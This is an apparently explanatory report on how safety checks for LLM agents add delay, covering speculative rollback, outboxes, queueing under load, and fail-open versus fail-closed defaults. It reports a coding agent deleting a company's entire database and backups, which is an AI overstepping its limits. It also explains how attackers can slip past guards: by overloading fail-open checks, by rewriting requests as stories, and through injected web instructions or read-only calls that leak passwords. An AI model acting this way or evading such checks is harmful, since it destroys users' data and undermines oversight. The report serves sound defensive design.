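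Cascades have a further weakness, because the strong check runs only on what the weak check flags. If a probe catches 95% of attacks and the second check confirms 98% of those, the system stops about 93% of attacks (0.95 × 0.98). A better second check can't raise that above 95%. Lin, Wu and colleagues saw this when they added a reasoning guard behind PGuard. On a test with jailbreaks, the average F1 rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because the second guard removed false alarms. The share of harmful answers caught stayed at 86.4%.

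A probe may miss exactly the attacks that need a stronger check. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as parts of a story, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. In a cascade, a rewritten request that scored below the probe's lower threshold would never reach Flash.

Developers can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but then more harmless requests wait. In the earlier example, where each escalated request waits an extra 400 ms, doubling the escalated share from 5.5% to 11% would raise the average delay from 22 to 44 ms. A company could find out what its probe misses by sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to the strong check later, when no user is waiting.

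Some checks need information that no probe can read from the model. A probe may detect from the activations that a customer is asking to cancel order 123, but it can't establish whether the order belongs to that customer. The system has to look that up in the shop's database, and the lookup takes the same time no matter how little compute the probe uses.

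## Can an agent go on working while its last step is being checked?

Some checks, such as those that query a database or write out their reasoning, take a noticeable time however well engineers tune them. An agent partway through a long task usually has other work to do in that time. It could take its next step while the last one is being checked, as long as it keeps a way to undo the new work if the check fails. Computer scientists call this speculative execution with rollback.

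### Running ahead of a security check

Long before language-model agents existed, researchers built a system that let ordinary programs keep running while they were being checked. *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, 2008) describes Speck, a modified version of Linux designed for security checks that are too slow to wait for. One of these checks, taint analysis, follows data from untrusted sources through a program's memory and raises an alarm if the data reaches a critical instruction. Taint analysis made a program about 18 times slower when run in the usual way.

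Speck lets the program continue at full speed on one processor core. Copies of the program on other cores repeat its work in stretches of 25 to 50 ms, with the checks switched on. If the program changes a file in the meantime, the operating system treats the change as provisional and records how to undo it. If a check fails, the system undoes everything that depended on the failed stretch.

The system can't undo showing text on a screen or sending data over a network, so it holds this output in a buffer until the checks pass. The program has to stop and wait before doing anything that the system can neither undo nor buffer. It also waits by default before any operation that the designers haven't specifically approved for running ahead.

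Holding output back in this way is the standard solution to what engineers call the output commit problem. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out. They are concerned with crashes, so before a system sends anything to the outside world, it has to be sure that no later failure will return it to a state that contradicts what it sent. With safety checks, the output has to wait until every check it depends on has passed.

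Running ahead also lets later checks start before earlier ones finish. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 600 ms each, and each step needs a 1,500 ms check:

| Arrangement | Time until the last verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent waits for each check | 21.0 s |
| The agent runs ahead, with one check at a time | 15.6 s |
| The agent runs ahead, with overlapping checks | 7.5 s |

Checks can overlap like this only if they don't need each other's results. One of Speck's checks searches memory for leaked data, and each search is independent of the others. On eight cores, it ran 7.5 times faster than the ordinary version. Taint analysis needs a map that every earlier check has updated. Even after Nightingale and colleagues redesigned it, it ran only twice as fast, which would still leave the program roughly nine times slower than with no check. Guards that keep a running record of an agent's session,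 such as QuadSentinel, face a similar limit.

### How far ahead to run

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) applies the same idea to language-model agents. A planning model divides a task into steps, each of which may use the results of earlier ones. After some steps, a verifier checks the output, for example by having a model criticise and revise the answer or by having two models debate it. Verification can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long.

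Sherlock runs the verifier in the background while later steps proceed with the unverified output. If the verifier changes the output, Sherlock normally discards every step that relied on the old version and reruns them with the new one.

The verifier's own running time limits how far ahead Sherlock goes. If the verifier takes time *v*, and the next steps take *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, Sherlock can run *d* steps ahead as long as

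*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ < *v*, with *n* = *d*

When several steps can run at the same time, only the slowest of them counts towards the sum. Users can also set a budget that stops Sherlock earlier. To estimate how much work it will throw away, Sherlock uses the match rate *m*, the share of outputs that the verifier leaves unchanged:

expected waste = (1 − *m*) × cost of the steps run ahead

The cost includes any verifiers attached to those steps.

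Suppose a verifier takes 4 seconds, and each of the following steps takes 1.5 seconds, costs 1 cent and has no verifier of its own. Sherlock can run two steps ahead, because a third would bring the total to 4.5 seconds. If the system waited for the verifier, the two steps would finish after 7 seconds. If it runs ahead and the verifier agrees, both the steps and the verdict are ready after 4 seconds. If the verifier disagrees, the system has to repeat the steps and finishes after 7 seconds, no later than if it had waited, but it has spent 2 cents on discarded work. The averages depend on the match rate:

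| Match rate | Average time | Average time saved | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.06 s | 2.94 s | 0.04 cents |
| 0.80 | 4.60 s | 2.40 s | 0.40 cents |
| 0.10 | 6.70 s | 0.30 s | 1.80 cents |

Ro and colleagues found that match rates were commonly above 0.6 to 0.8 on instruction-following, coding and mathematics tasks, but only 0.10 to 0.13 for some verifiers on tasks that used tools. At those low rates, continuing before the check finishes saves very little time and wastes most of the extra work.

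Sherlock's verifiers test whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. A safety check usually has a much higher match rate, because most of what an agent does is harmless. The first row of the table represents a check that flags 2% of steps. On time and cost alone, running ahead therefore suits safety checks better than it suits Sherlock's verifiers.

The consequences of working ahead of a check depend on the kind of error the agent has made. After an arithmetic mistake, the extra steps are useless, but if the agent has followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, it spends those steps working for the attacker.

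Going back is also harder after a failed safety check. Sherlock's verifier supplies a corrected output from which the system can resume, but many guards return only a verdict. The hidden instructions also remain in the text the agent has read, so repeating the flagged step may well produce the same action. The system would have to return to a point before the agent read that page, or end the task. Speck ends a program that fails a check, because an attacker may control the program.

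Ro and colleagues tested Sherlock on a server with eight A100 GPUs, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the main steps. They compared it with a version that waited for each verifier. The table shows how much sooner the final verified result arrived:

| Benchmark | Average | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 21.9% | 18.5% | 52.0% |
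| OMEGA (mathematics) | 30.6% | 41.1% | 5.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.7% | 49.1% | 52.6% |

The agents finished their unverified work 51% to 63% sooner on average, a larger improvement than for the verified results. The difference is probably partly due to where Sherlock puts its verifiers. When Ro and colleagues deliberately introduced errors, those in the last step did the most damage, so Sherlock always gives that step priority for verification. The agent has no later step to run during that check, so the user has to wait for all of it.

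Ro and colleagues don't explain why the slowest OMEGA runs improved by only 5.5%. Running ahead saves no time on a step that the verifier revises, and difficult problems may be slow and also likely to need revision. Whatever the cause, a company that promises customers a maximum response time can't rely on the average saving.

On instruction-following and tool-use tasks, Sherlock avoids some rollbacks by keeping the later work if the original and revised outputs have enough wording in common. That makes sense when the verifier has only rephrased a paragraph, but it would be dangerous for a safety check, because two payment instructions can differ only in the account number.

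### What the software can undo

Discarding a model's text is easy, but agents also edit files, run programs and contact other services. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can make some of these actions reversible, though its goal was to hide the time taken by tools, not by safety checks. The system predicts a command that the agent is likely to issue and starts it early in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The copy shares the original's files and stores only the changes separately.

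When the agent issues its actual command, AOSpec keeps the early result only if the command is identical and the copy started from the same version of the files. Otherwise, it discards the copy and runs the command normally. Chen, Guo and colleagues replayed recorded runs of command-line tasks at different model speeds. The average time fell by 11.8% for a model writing 50 tokens a second and by 32.5% for one writing 1,000. The reduction was larger at the higher speed because tools take up more of the total time when the model is fast.

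The same kind of copy could keep a safety check from delaying the agent. The software would run the agent's command in the copy, let the agent continue from the result, and adopt the changes once the check passed. On StepGuard's test tasks, the agent made about four tool calls in 35 seconds, so it would usually have several seconds of other work during each 0.6-second check. If every call could run in a copy, the user might wait only for the last check, which would reduce the total wait for checks from about 2.5 seconds to 0.6.

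Many calls can't run before their check finishes. AOSpec covers only the file system, not inputs or effects outside it, and it doesn't run actions early if it can't isolate them. StepGuard's test tasks include emails and bank transfers, and restoring a copy of the agent's files doesn't reverse a transfer.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays such actions. It treats a task as one transaction. The agent changes provisional copies of files, while its messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the changes and the outbox together before it makes the changes permanent and sends anything. If they fail the check, it discards the changes and blocks the messages. Undoing the local changes took a median of 4.17 ms, so the rollback itself adds almost no delay.

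An outbox works well for a message that doesn't need a reply. But if an assistant has to cancel an order and tell the customer the refund amount, it may need the shop's response to the cancellation first. While the cancellation is in the outbox, the assistant can draft the rest of its message but can't fill in the amount. An early message may also wait much longer than its own check takes, because Cordon releases outgoing actions only after it has examined the whole transaction.

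Some actions can be reasonably remedied even after they have taken effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent carry out reversible external actions before the transaction is final, and compensates for them where possible if the transaction fails. Irreversible actions are held back until the end. An agent could, for example, book a hotel room early and cancel it if a check failed. Cancelling is weaker than a rollback, because the hotel may charge a fee and the customer may already have received a confirmation.

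To use any of these methods, the software has to know which actions it can undo. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a system that predicts an agent's next tool call from its earlier ones and can run that call before the main model has confirmed it. Song and colleagues argue that the test should be whether running the call early could cause an effect in the outside world that nobody can reverse. They reject a test programmers often use, which is whether the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, but if the system deletes the wrong file, the file is still lost.

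They then simulated sequences of 400 calls, a little under half of which used tools with irreversible effects. Running every predicted call early caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions. Running the irreversible tools early only when the system was confident in its prediction still caused 40. Making those tools always wait for confirmation necessarily caused none, but it delayed about 41 calls that the system had predicted correctly. This result depends on correct labels, because a tool wrongly marked as reversible would still run early.

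Song and colleagues count tools that only read information as safe to run early. But *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that once an outside service has received a request, the agent's software can't unsend it, even if it throws away the reply. An attacker could exploit this by telling an agent to open a page on the attacker's server, with a customer's password in the page's address. The server would receive the password even though the agent was only reading a page. Requests like this therefore have to wait for the check.

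### A single check before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to avoid stopping the agent between steps. StepGuard judges each tool call before it runs, whereas AgentDoG lets the agent finish all its work first. The software records the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, then holds the final reply while the guard reads the whole record. Liu and colleagues chose this design because a long task can involve dozens or even hundreds of tool calls, and the delays from checking each one would add up. The design is also easier to install, because the common agent frameworks all let developers add a check just before the reply but differ in where else they allow one.

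AgentDoG's single check can take a long time because the guard writes an analysis before its verdict. On one test, the version with 4 billion parameters wrote an average of 409 tokens at about 21 ms each. Including the time to read the record, the check took almost 9 seconds, enough time for 14 of StepGuard's checks. AgentDoG writes only about twice as much text per check, so if both guards wrote at the same speed, its check would take about as long as two of StepGuard's.

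AgentDoG therefore saves a lot of time on a task with a hundred calls if the alternative is to stop for each one. But if the checks on each call run while the agent keeps working in an isolated copy, the user might wait only for the last check, whereas AgentDoG's whole check still comes after the agent has finished.

A check before the reply can prevent harm that the reply itself would cause. For example, withholding a reply that contains an agent's hidden instructions keeps them from the user. In 260 attempts to make an agent reveal such instructions and similar information, the 4-billion-parameter guard reduced the share of unsafe replies from 42% to 27%.

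The result on 16 financial cases is harder to interpret. The number of unsafe cases fell from nine to three, but the test counts a case as unsafe when the reply indicates that the agent completed a harmful financial action. If the agent has already moved the money, blocking the reply improves the score but doesn't reverse the transfer. It may even make things worse, because the user no longer learns about the transfer.

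For a third test, Liu and colleagues kept only 35 cases in which a guard could still judge the harm from the final reply. Many of the original attacks did their damage earlier, through actions outside the system. The results therefore don't show how much harm occurs before AgentDoG's check begins. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't fully prevent such harm, and recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, limits on the agent's permissions, and human approval for high-risk actions.

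### Harm that takes several steps

Reading the whole record does help when harm comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless. In an example from Chen, Dong and colleagues, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are normal parts of the job, but together they can leak information derived from the key. StepGuard receives the earlier context when it judges a call, but Zheng and colleagues still list better detection of such combinations as future work.

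Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It stopped all 45 before they had permanent effects, while versions of existing defences that the researchers adapted for the comparison stopped 14. Like AgentDoG, Cordon examines the whole task, but it does so while the Slack message is still in the outbox.

On ordinary tasks, the agent finished about a quarter sooner with Cordon than without it. It also used about a quarter fewer tokens, so, as with SeerGuard, it probably did less work. Chen, Dong and colleagues didn't count the time people took to approve actions, which could matter more to a user than the time saved.

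### Guards that predict consequences

If a guard could predict an action's consequences, a system could release harmless actions immediately and hold only the dangerous ones. DreamGuard, SafePred and SeerGuard are all designed to make such predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much these predictions help.

Four models acted as agents on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with predictions that could block an action and make the agent revise it. The table compares no predictions with predictions that could block actions. The first two results columns show scores out of 100, and the last shows the share of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

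| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models safer on the digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less of the work. On the household tasks, only Gemini safely completed more tasks. Optional advice helped less on the digital tasks, where it slightly raised two models' safety scores and lowered those of the other two.

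When the predictions could block actions, they also raised token use. The average digital task used 6.3 times as many tokens as it did without predictions, and the average household task used about three times as many. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long the tasks took, but if a guard has to approve every action before it runs, the agent has to wait for much of that extra work.

The guards generally predicted the risk of the next action better than risks several actions ahead. This is a serious weakness for a system that releases actions early, because the guard has to predict whether an action will cause harm later.

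Some of the improvement in safety didn't come from accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score on the digital tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

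Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in a separate sandbox and gave Qwen the actual result instead of a prediction, much as a system would if it ran ahead in an isolated copy. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. The sandbox showed only what one action did, not what the agent would do with the result. If the agent in the Slack example had read the logs in a sandbox, the check would have found nothing wrong, because the leak was still two steps away.

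## What happens under heavy load, or when a check is late?

Running a check alongside other work hides its delay only if there is spare hardware to run it on. A check that adds no delay in a test on an idle machine can still slow everyone down when the machine is busy.

### Sharing a busy machine

The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a request's arrival to its completion:

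mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a machine has a capacity of 10 requests per second and receives 8 per second, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds. On average, a request takes 0.1 seconds to process and spends 0.4 seconds waiting behind earlier requests.

Now suppose that safety checks run on the same machine. If they add 1% to the work for each request, capacity falls to 10 / 1.01 = 9.90 requests a second, and the mean time rises to about 0.53 seconds. If they add 23.7%, as Anthropic's 2025 classifiers did, capacity falls to 8.08 and the mean time rises to about 11.9 seconds. These checks add only 24 ms of work per request, but the machine is busy 99% of the time instead of 80%, so the queue rarely empties.

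| Arrivals per second | No checks | Checks add 1% | Checks add 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.32 s |
| 8 | 0.50 s | 0.53 s | 11.9 s |
| 9 | 1.00 s | 1.11 s | The queue keeps growing |

An operator who buys 23.7% more capacity gets back to 0.5 seconds. The checks then cost money without slowing the system, but only if someone has planned for the busiest hour.

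The formula assumes that one machine handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that processing times follow an exponential distribution. Real GPU servers process many requests together, so their times will differ from the formula's. The 11.9 seconds is a long-run average. A queue that long would take an hour or more to build up, so a short rush would cause shorter delays.

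Heavy load can greatly increase the time a guard model takes to check a request. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) introduces a family of small guard models and tests them on an A100 GPU. One model, with 147 million parameters, took 20 ms when it received one request at a time. In a test with many simultaneous requests, it handled 193.6 requests per second, but the median time rose to 480 ms, the p95 to 750 ms and the p99 to 900 ms. The two tests may have used different software to run the model, which could explain a small part of the gap.

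Most of the increase probably comes from batching. The server could process up to 64 requests together, and at 193.6 requests a second, a full batch takes about 330 ms. A request that arrived halfway through a batch would wait about 165 ms for that batch to finish and another 330 ms for its own, a total close to the measured median.

Suppose this guard runs in parallel with a main model that takes 600 ms. On an idle GPU, the guard finishes 580 ms before the main model. Under the heavy load, more than half of the checks still finish in time, but one in 20 delays the answer by at least 150 ms, and one in 100 by at least 300 ms.

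The slowest requests can take even longer well before the hardware is fully used. *Persona Guardrail*, from the ride-hailing company Uber, reports a test of its guard on a single accelerator. As the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median latency rose only from 19 to 25 ms. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms, passing 100 ms at 30 requests a second. The accelerator was never more than 65% busy. Uber's 100 ms target applies to the 90th percentile, which stayed near 60 ms, so the guard met it throughout.

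### Waiting for the slowest of several checks

When several checks run at once and all of them have to pass, a request is late if any one of them is late. If each of *n* checks is slow a share *s* of the time, and they are slow independently of each other, the share of requests delayed is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With five checks that are each slow 1% of the time, 4.9% of requests have at least one slow check. Adding a sixth check raises this to 5.9%, which makes the product's p95 latency as long as a slow check, even though no single check has become slower. An agent that takes ten steps, with five checks at each step, has at least one slow check in about 39% of its tasks.

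Engineers first dealt with this effect in large web services, where one search may need replies from many computers. If a search needs replies from 100 computers and each is slow 1% of the time, 63% of searches are slow.

Keeping delayed requests to 1% with five checks means each check can be slow only 0.2% of the time. A check's typical time is therefore a poor guide to how fast the product will respond. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a lightweight guard whose fastest versions are meant for chatbots and voice assistants. One version had a median time of 41 ms and a 99th percentile of 326 ms, eight times as long.

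Checks that share a GPU tend to be slow at the same moments, so the formula can overstate how many requests are delayed. In the extreme case, all five checks are slow on the same 1% of requests, and only those requests are delayed. But sharing a GPU also makes each check slow more often, as the queueing example shows.

A common remedy for a late check is to send a second copy to another server and use whichever verdict comes back first. If the system sends the copy only after the check has taken longer than 95% of checks usually do, it sends about 5% more requests. The second copy helps when one server has a brief problem, but if every guard server is overloaded, the extra copies make the queues longer.

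### When no verdict arrives

An overloaded guard may not return a verdict. In the *GLiNER Guard* load test, an older model, GLiNER2, returned errors for 13% of requests when run on one of the three software systems tested. A product with a time limit also lacks a verdict if a check is still running at the deadline. It can then fail open, which lets the request or answer through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it.

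Many products fail open unless the customer changes a setting. If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library can't run, the library by default reports no violation and carries on. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so a developer who mistypes the guard model's name could launch an application that seems to work but never performs the check. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" mode, which a developer might easily take to mean that it blocks. The stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead.

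According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to Azure OpenAI also goes ahead unfiltered if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response has the usual success code, and the only sign of the missing check is an error message inside the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to look for this message, and an application that finds it can fail closed by withholding the unfiltered answer.

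Future AGI's *Guardrail checks* describes a default limit of five seconds per check, after which the request goes through. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes similar defaults for DefenseClaw, its security software for agents, when the gateway returns an unusable response or can't be reached.

Other companies block requests by default. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* rejects a request if its Model Armor check fails and the customer hasn't specified what to do. API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, used to let requests through by default when a guard service failed, but has blocked them by default since version 0.11.0, according to its *Guardrail Behavior*. During an outage, the same configuration file can therefore let requests through on an older version of the gateway and block them on a newer one.

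When a verdict is missing, Cloudflare stops the request if the customer has set any category of harm to "block". If the customer has set categories only to "flag", the request proceeds. This makes sense because a flag wouldn't have stopped the request anyway, so the customer loses only a log entry.

Failing closed gives a stronger guarantee but makes the product depend on every guard. The Traefik gateway's *Parallel LLM Guard* runs several guards at once and returns an error to the user if any of them fails. Suppose a product uses five guard services, each unavailable 0.1% of the time and never two at once. Some guard will be unavailable for about 3.6 hours a month, compared with 43 minutes if there were only one. Failing closed takes the product down for those hours, whereas failing open keeps it running with one check missing. Users whose requests are refused during an overload may also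 try again, which adds to the load.

Failing open is more dangerous when someone is trying to get past the guard, because they can avoid the check by slowing it down. An attacker could flood the system with requests or send a very long prompt. Cloudflare, for example, splits long texts into pieces and checks them in separate requests, which can take longer. If the system fails closed, the attacker could stop the service for other users but couldn't get a harmful request through this way. But failing closed is safe only if stopping is harmless, which may not be true of a moving vehicle.

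If a guard model misses its deadline, the system can fall back on a faster check that has already finished, such as a set of rules or a probe. The system would miss more attacks than usual, but it would still stop the obvious ones.

### How a time limit weakens an unchanged policy

API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* shows how to limit the wait for a verdict, using two seconds as its example. The alternative is a "serial" mode that waits as long as the check takes. The queueing model gives a rough idea of how often a guard would miss such a limit. Under the same assumptions, the share of checks still unfinished after a time *t* is

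*e*^(−(capacity − arrivals) × *t*)

For a guard that can handle 10 checks a second, a two-second limit gives these results:

| Checks requested per second | Mean time | No verdict after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.005% |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 1.8% |
| 9 | 1.0 s | 13.5% |
| 9.5 | 2.0 s | 36.8% |

If the system fails open, more than a third of requests pass unchecked in the last row. The guard, its rules and the time limit are the same as in the first row, and only the traffic has changed. If the system fails closed, it refuses those requests instead. (The figures assume that late checks keep running. Cancelling them would shorten the queue and reduce the share that miss the limit.)

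Some software goes further and switches off the checks for everyone. open-appsec's *Setup Behavior Upon Failure* describes a website firewall that checks traffic for attacks without using a language model. By default, it lets traffic through if it hasn't reached a verdict within three seconds. If it fails to inspect five requests within 20 seconds, it lets all traffic through uninspected for a minute. If the problem recurs, it does so for five minutes, then for ten. It also stops inspecting traffic when its processor use stays above 85% for 30 seconds, and resumes once use has stayed below 60% for 30 seconds.

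At eight checks a second, the guard in the table would miss a three-second limit less than once every 20 seconds. At nine checks a second, it would miss the limit about nine times every 20 seconds, nearly twice the number at which open-appsec's software turns off inspection. A one-eighth increase in traffic could therefore take a system from checking almost everything to checking nothing for a minute at a time.

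A time limit can also be too short for a guard even when load is low. Bhavsar recommends that a guard fail open (let the request through) if it exceeds a 200 ms budget, with "aggressive alerting". Cloudflare's check typically takes about 500 ms, so applying this rule to it would let nearly every request through unchecked. A guard as variable as the one in *Reflex-Guard* would exceed the limit on at least 1% of requests. With five independent guards like it, about 5% of requests would miss at least one check.

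In a cascade, a time limit can reduce safety even when no check is late. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) runs a quick classifier on an ordinary processor and sends low-confidence cases to a larger model on a separate AI chip. It sets the confidence threshold for escalation to minimise errors, with an extra penalty for false alarms, while keeping the average time within a fixed limit. A tight limit can rule out the threshold that would produce the fewest errors.

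For example, if a second check takes 400 ms and the company allows it to add 20 ms to the average request, the system can escalate 20 / 400 = 5% of requests. If heavy load doubles the check's time to 800 ms, the same allowance covers only 2.5%. Chen fixes the confidence level in advance, so it wouldn't change under heavy load. A company that adjusted it to stay within the 20 ms allowance would leave half of the doubtful requests to the quick check alone.

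The limit may already have lowered safety when the company chose its guard. Uber compared several models for *Persona Guardrail*. The one it deployed had a median time of 95 ms and wrongly approved 15% of a general set of attacks. A slower model wrongly approved only 7%, but its median of 150 ms exceeded Uber's target, and it also blocked slightly more legitimate requests. In Uber's load test of the finished system, the deployed model's median was 25 ms or less, excluding network delays. The slower model might therefore also meet the target with the same improvements to the serving software.

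A company that fails open, letting requests through when a check fails or is late, can know how much traffic goes unchecked only if it counts those requests. API7's gateway keeps a running count of them and records the reason the check failed, such as a timeout. Response times won't reveal the problem, because a request that skips a late check finishes sooner than one that waits for it.

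## When must the system wait for the verdict?

A system can wait for a check before the model starts, before the user sees any text, or before an action takes effect. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to cancel order 123, and the check takes two seconds. If the system waits before starting, the model does nothing for two seconds. If it waits before releasing text, the model can draft a reply that the customer doesn't see yet. If it waits only before acting, the customer can read about the cancellation policy while the cancellation is on hold.

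A check has to finish before the model starts only if it keeps private data from reaching another company, rewrites the request, or guards a tool whose actions the system can't delay. Most other reasons for waiting apply only to releasing text or taking action, so the model can work while those checks run.

### When the next step depends on the verdict

Verdicts other than pass or block create new work. An insurer's assistant might have to send a question to a specialised model, transfer the customer to a person along with a summary of the conversation, or rewrite the answer without medical advice.

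The system could start the follow-up work for every possible verdict while the check runs. If the check takes *g* and the follow-up work takes *b*, this cuts the wait from *g* + *b* to max(*g*, *b*). But with *k* possible verdicts, the system may have to do up to *k* times as much work. Suppose a 400 ms check has four possible verdicts, and the follow-up to each takes 600 ms and costs 1 cent. Preparing all four cuts the wait from 1,000 ms to 600 ms and raises the cost from 1 cent to 4 cents.

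Much of that money is wasted if one verdict is far more common than the others. If 95% of requests get the same verdict, preparing only for that one costs 1.05 cents and saves 380 ms on average. Preparing for the other three as well costs another 2.95 cents and saves only 20 ms more.

In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off for agents that guess their next step. In chess games between language models, a fast model guessed three possible moves while the opponent was still thinking, and the waiting player began analysing a reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, which shortened the games by 19.5%. By their formula, three different guesses with that accuracy use at least 160% more tokens than ordinary play. Following only the guesses that seemed more than 50% likely to be right used fewer extra tokens than always following one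 guess, and saved more time than always following one or two.

Each prepared branch also needs its own copy of anything it might change. *B-PASTE* (2026), a design for agents with limited computing resources, runs each branch in an isolated copy and marks points that side effects can't pass without confirmation. The number of copies grows quickly when checks run in sequence, because two checks with four verdicts each have 16 possible outcomes.

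Preparing the next step before the verdict arrives stops being practical when the model has to use an explanation in that verdict. Amazon Bedrock offers a check that translates an answer into logical statements and compares them with a company's written rules. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* lists seven possible findings and recommends a next step for each. Some steps are easy to prepare, such as sending the answer unchanged or showing a standard apology. But if the answer breaks the rules, the application has to tell the model which ones it broke and ask for a new version. With 50 rules, the application would have to prepare 1,275 different requests just to cover answers that break one or two of them.

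If the system rewrites an answer, the new version needs its own check. AWS suggests stopping after two to five rounds. If writing an answer takes 4 seconds and checking it takes 1 second, five rewrites add 25 seconds. Running the steps in parallel can't avoid this delay because each step depends on the result of the one before.

A guard's verdict can be worth waiting for when it comes with written feedback. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" includes written feedback, which the agent uses to remove the harmful part of its plan and continue the user's task. The paper compares this guard with an earlier one, TS-Guard, in the same feedback loop. When attackers hid instructions in tool results, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 81% of its tasks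 with the new guard and 13% with TS-Guard. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time with the new guard and 4% with TS-Guard. The two guards were also trained differently, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap in task completion. With GPT-5.1, that gap was much smaller (73% against 52%).

Sun and colleagues' guard writes its analysis before its decision, so even harmless actions have to wait for the analysis. Putting the decision first, as Safety Sentry does, would save time, but the decision could no longer draw on the analysis.

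### Redacting names

Redaction is the most common case in which a verdict changes the text. AWS's Bedrock service lets customers either block a request that contains private data or mask the data, for example by replacing a person's name with the tag NAME-1. The system can't mask a name it has already sent, so Bedrock doesn't offer masking in its asynchronous mode.

Preparing every redacted version in advance doesn't help here, because the user is waiting for the system to find the names, and putting in the tags takes almost no time. An answer with ten words that might be names also has 1,024 possible versions.

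A system can shorten the wait by masking too much at first. It could use a fast rule to hide every word that might be a name, release the rest, and restore the harmless words once a slower check has cleared them. This is safe as long as the fast rule catches every name the slow check would catch. On a screen, the reader would see gaps where words like "Rose" or "May" belong, which is tolerable for half a second, but a voice assistant would have to pause instead.

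Another way is to keep the names from the model. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for managing cloud computers in which the model sees stand-ins for details such as network addresses. The surrounding software keeps the mapping to the real values and restores them only when it carries out an approved action. A shop could do the same with customers' names. The model would write its answer with tags in place of names, and the software would fill in the customer's own name after confirming who they were. The model couldn't reveal another customer's name because it would never have received one.

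Swapping out names before the answer starts replaces a wait during the answer with a shorter one beforehand. It works best when the names are in known database fields, where the software can swap them without searching. The software still needs a check to find names in an email or a complaint, and a description such as "the only dentist in the village" can identify someone without a name. Some software also can't rewrite every kind of input. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the gateway can't change the text of attached documents, so a rule that would mask something in a document blocks the whole request instead.

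### Actions that nobody can undo

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. A check that returned its verdict one second after that call would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

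Payments and sent messages have the same problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, explains that many effects on outside systems can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own the system it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back changes.

The agent can still do much of the task before the verdict. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), a paper on training agents to predict their own next tool call, suggests running ahead only through steps that read information. An agent handling a refund could find the order, read the returns policy and calculate the amount, then stop before the payment. It could also draft the payment instruction and the email to the customer, since a draft affects nobody until the system sends it.

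A system can also delay sending a message, as Cordon does with its outbox. In Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, the software immediately notifies the agent that the message is in the queue, so the agent can move on to other work. The recipient of an email rarely notices a delay of a few seconds.

Compensating actions, such as refunding a charge afterwards, are much weaker. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an agent tried to send an email and the task then failed, in some cases because a final check rejected it. The table shows how many emails went out anyway:

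| Method | Emails sent that should have been stopped |
|---|---|
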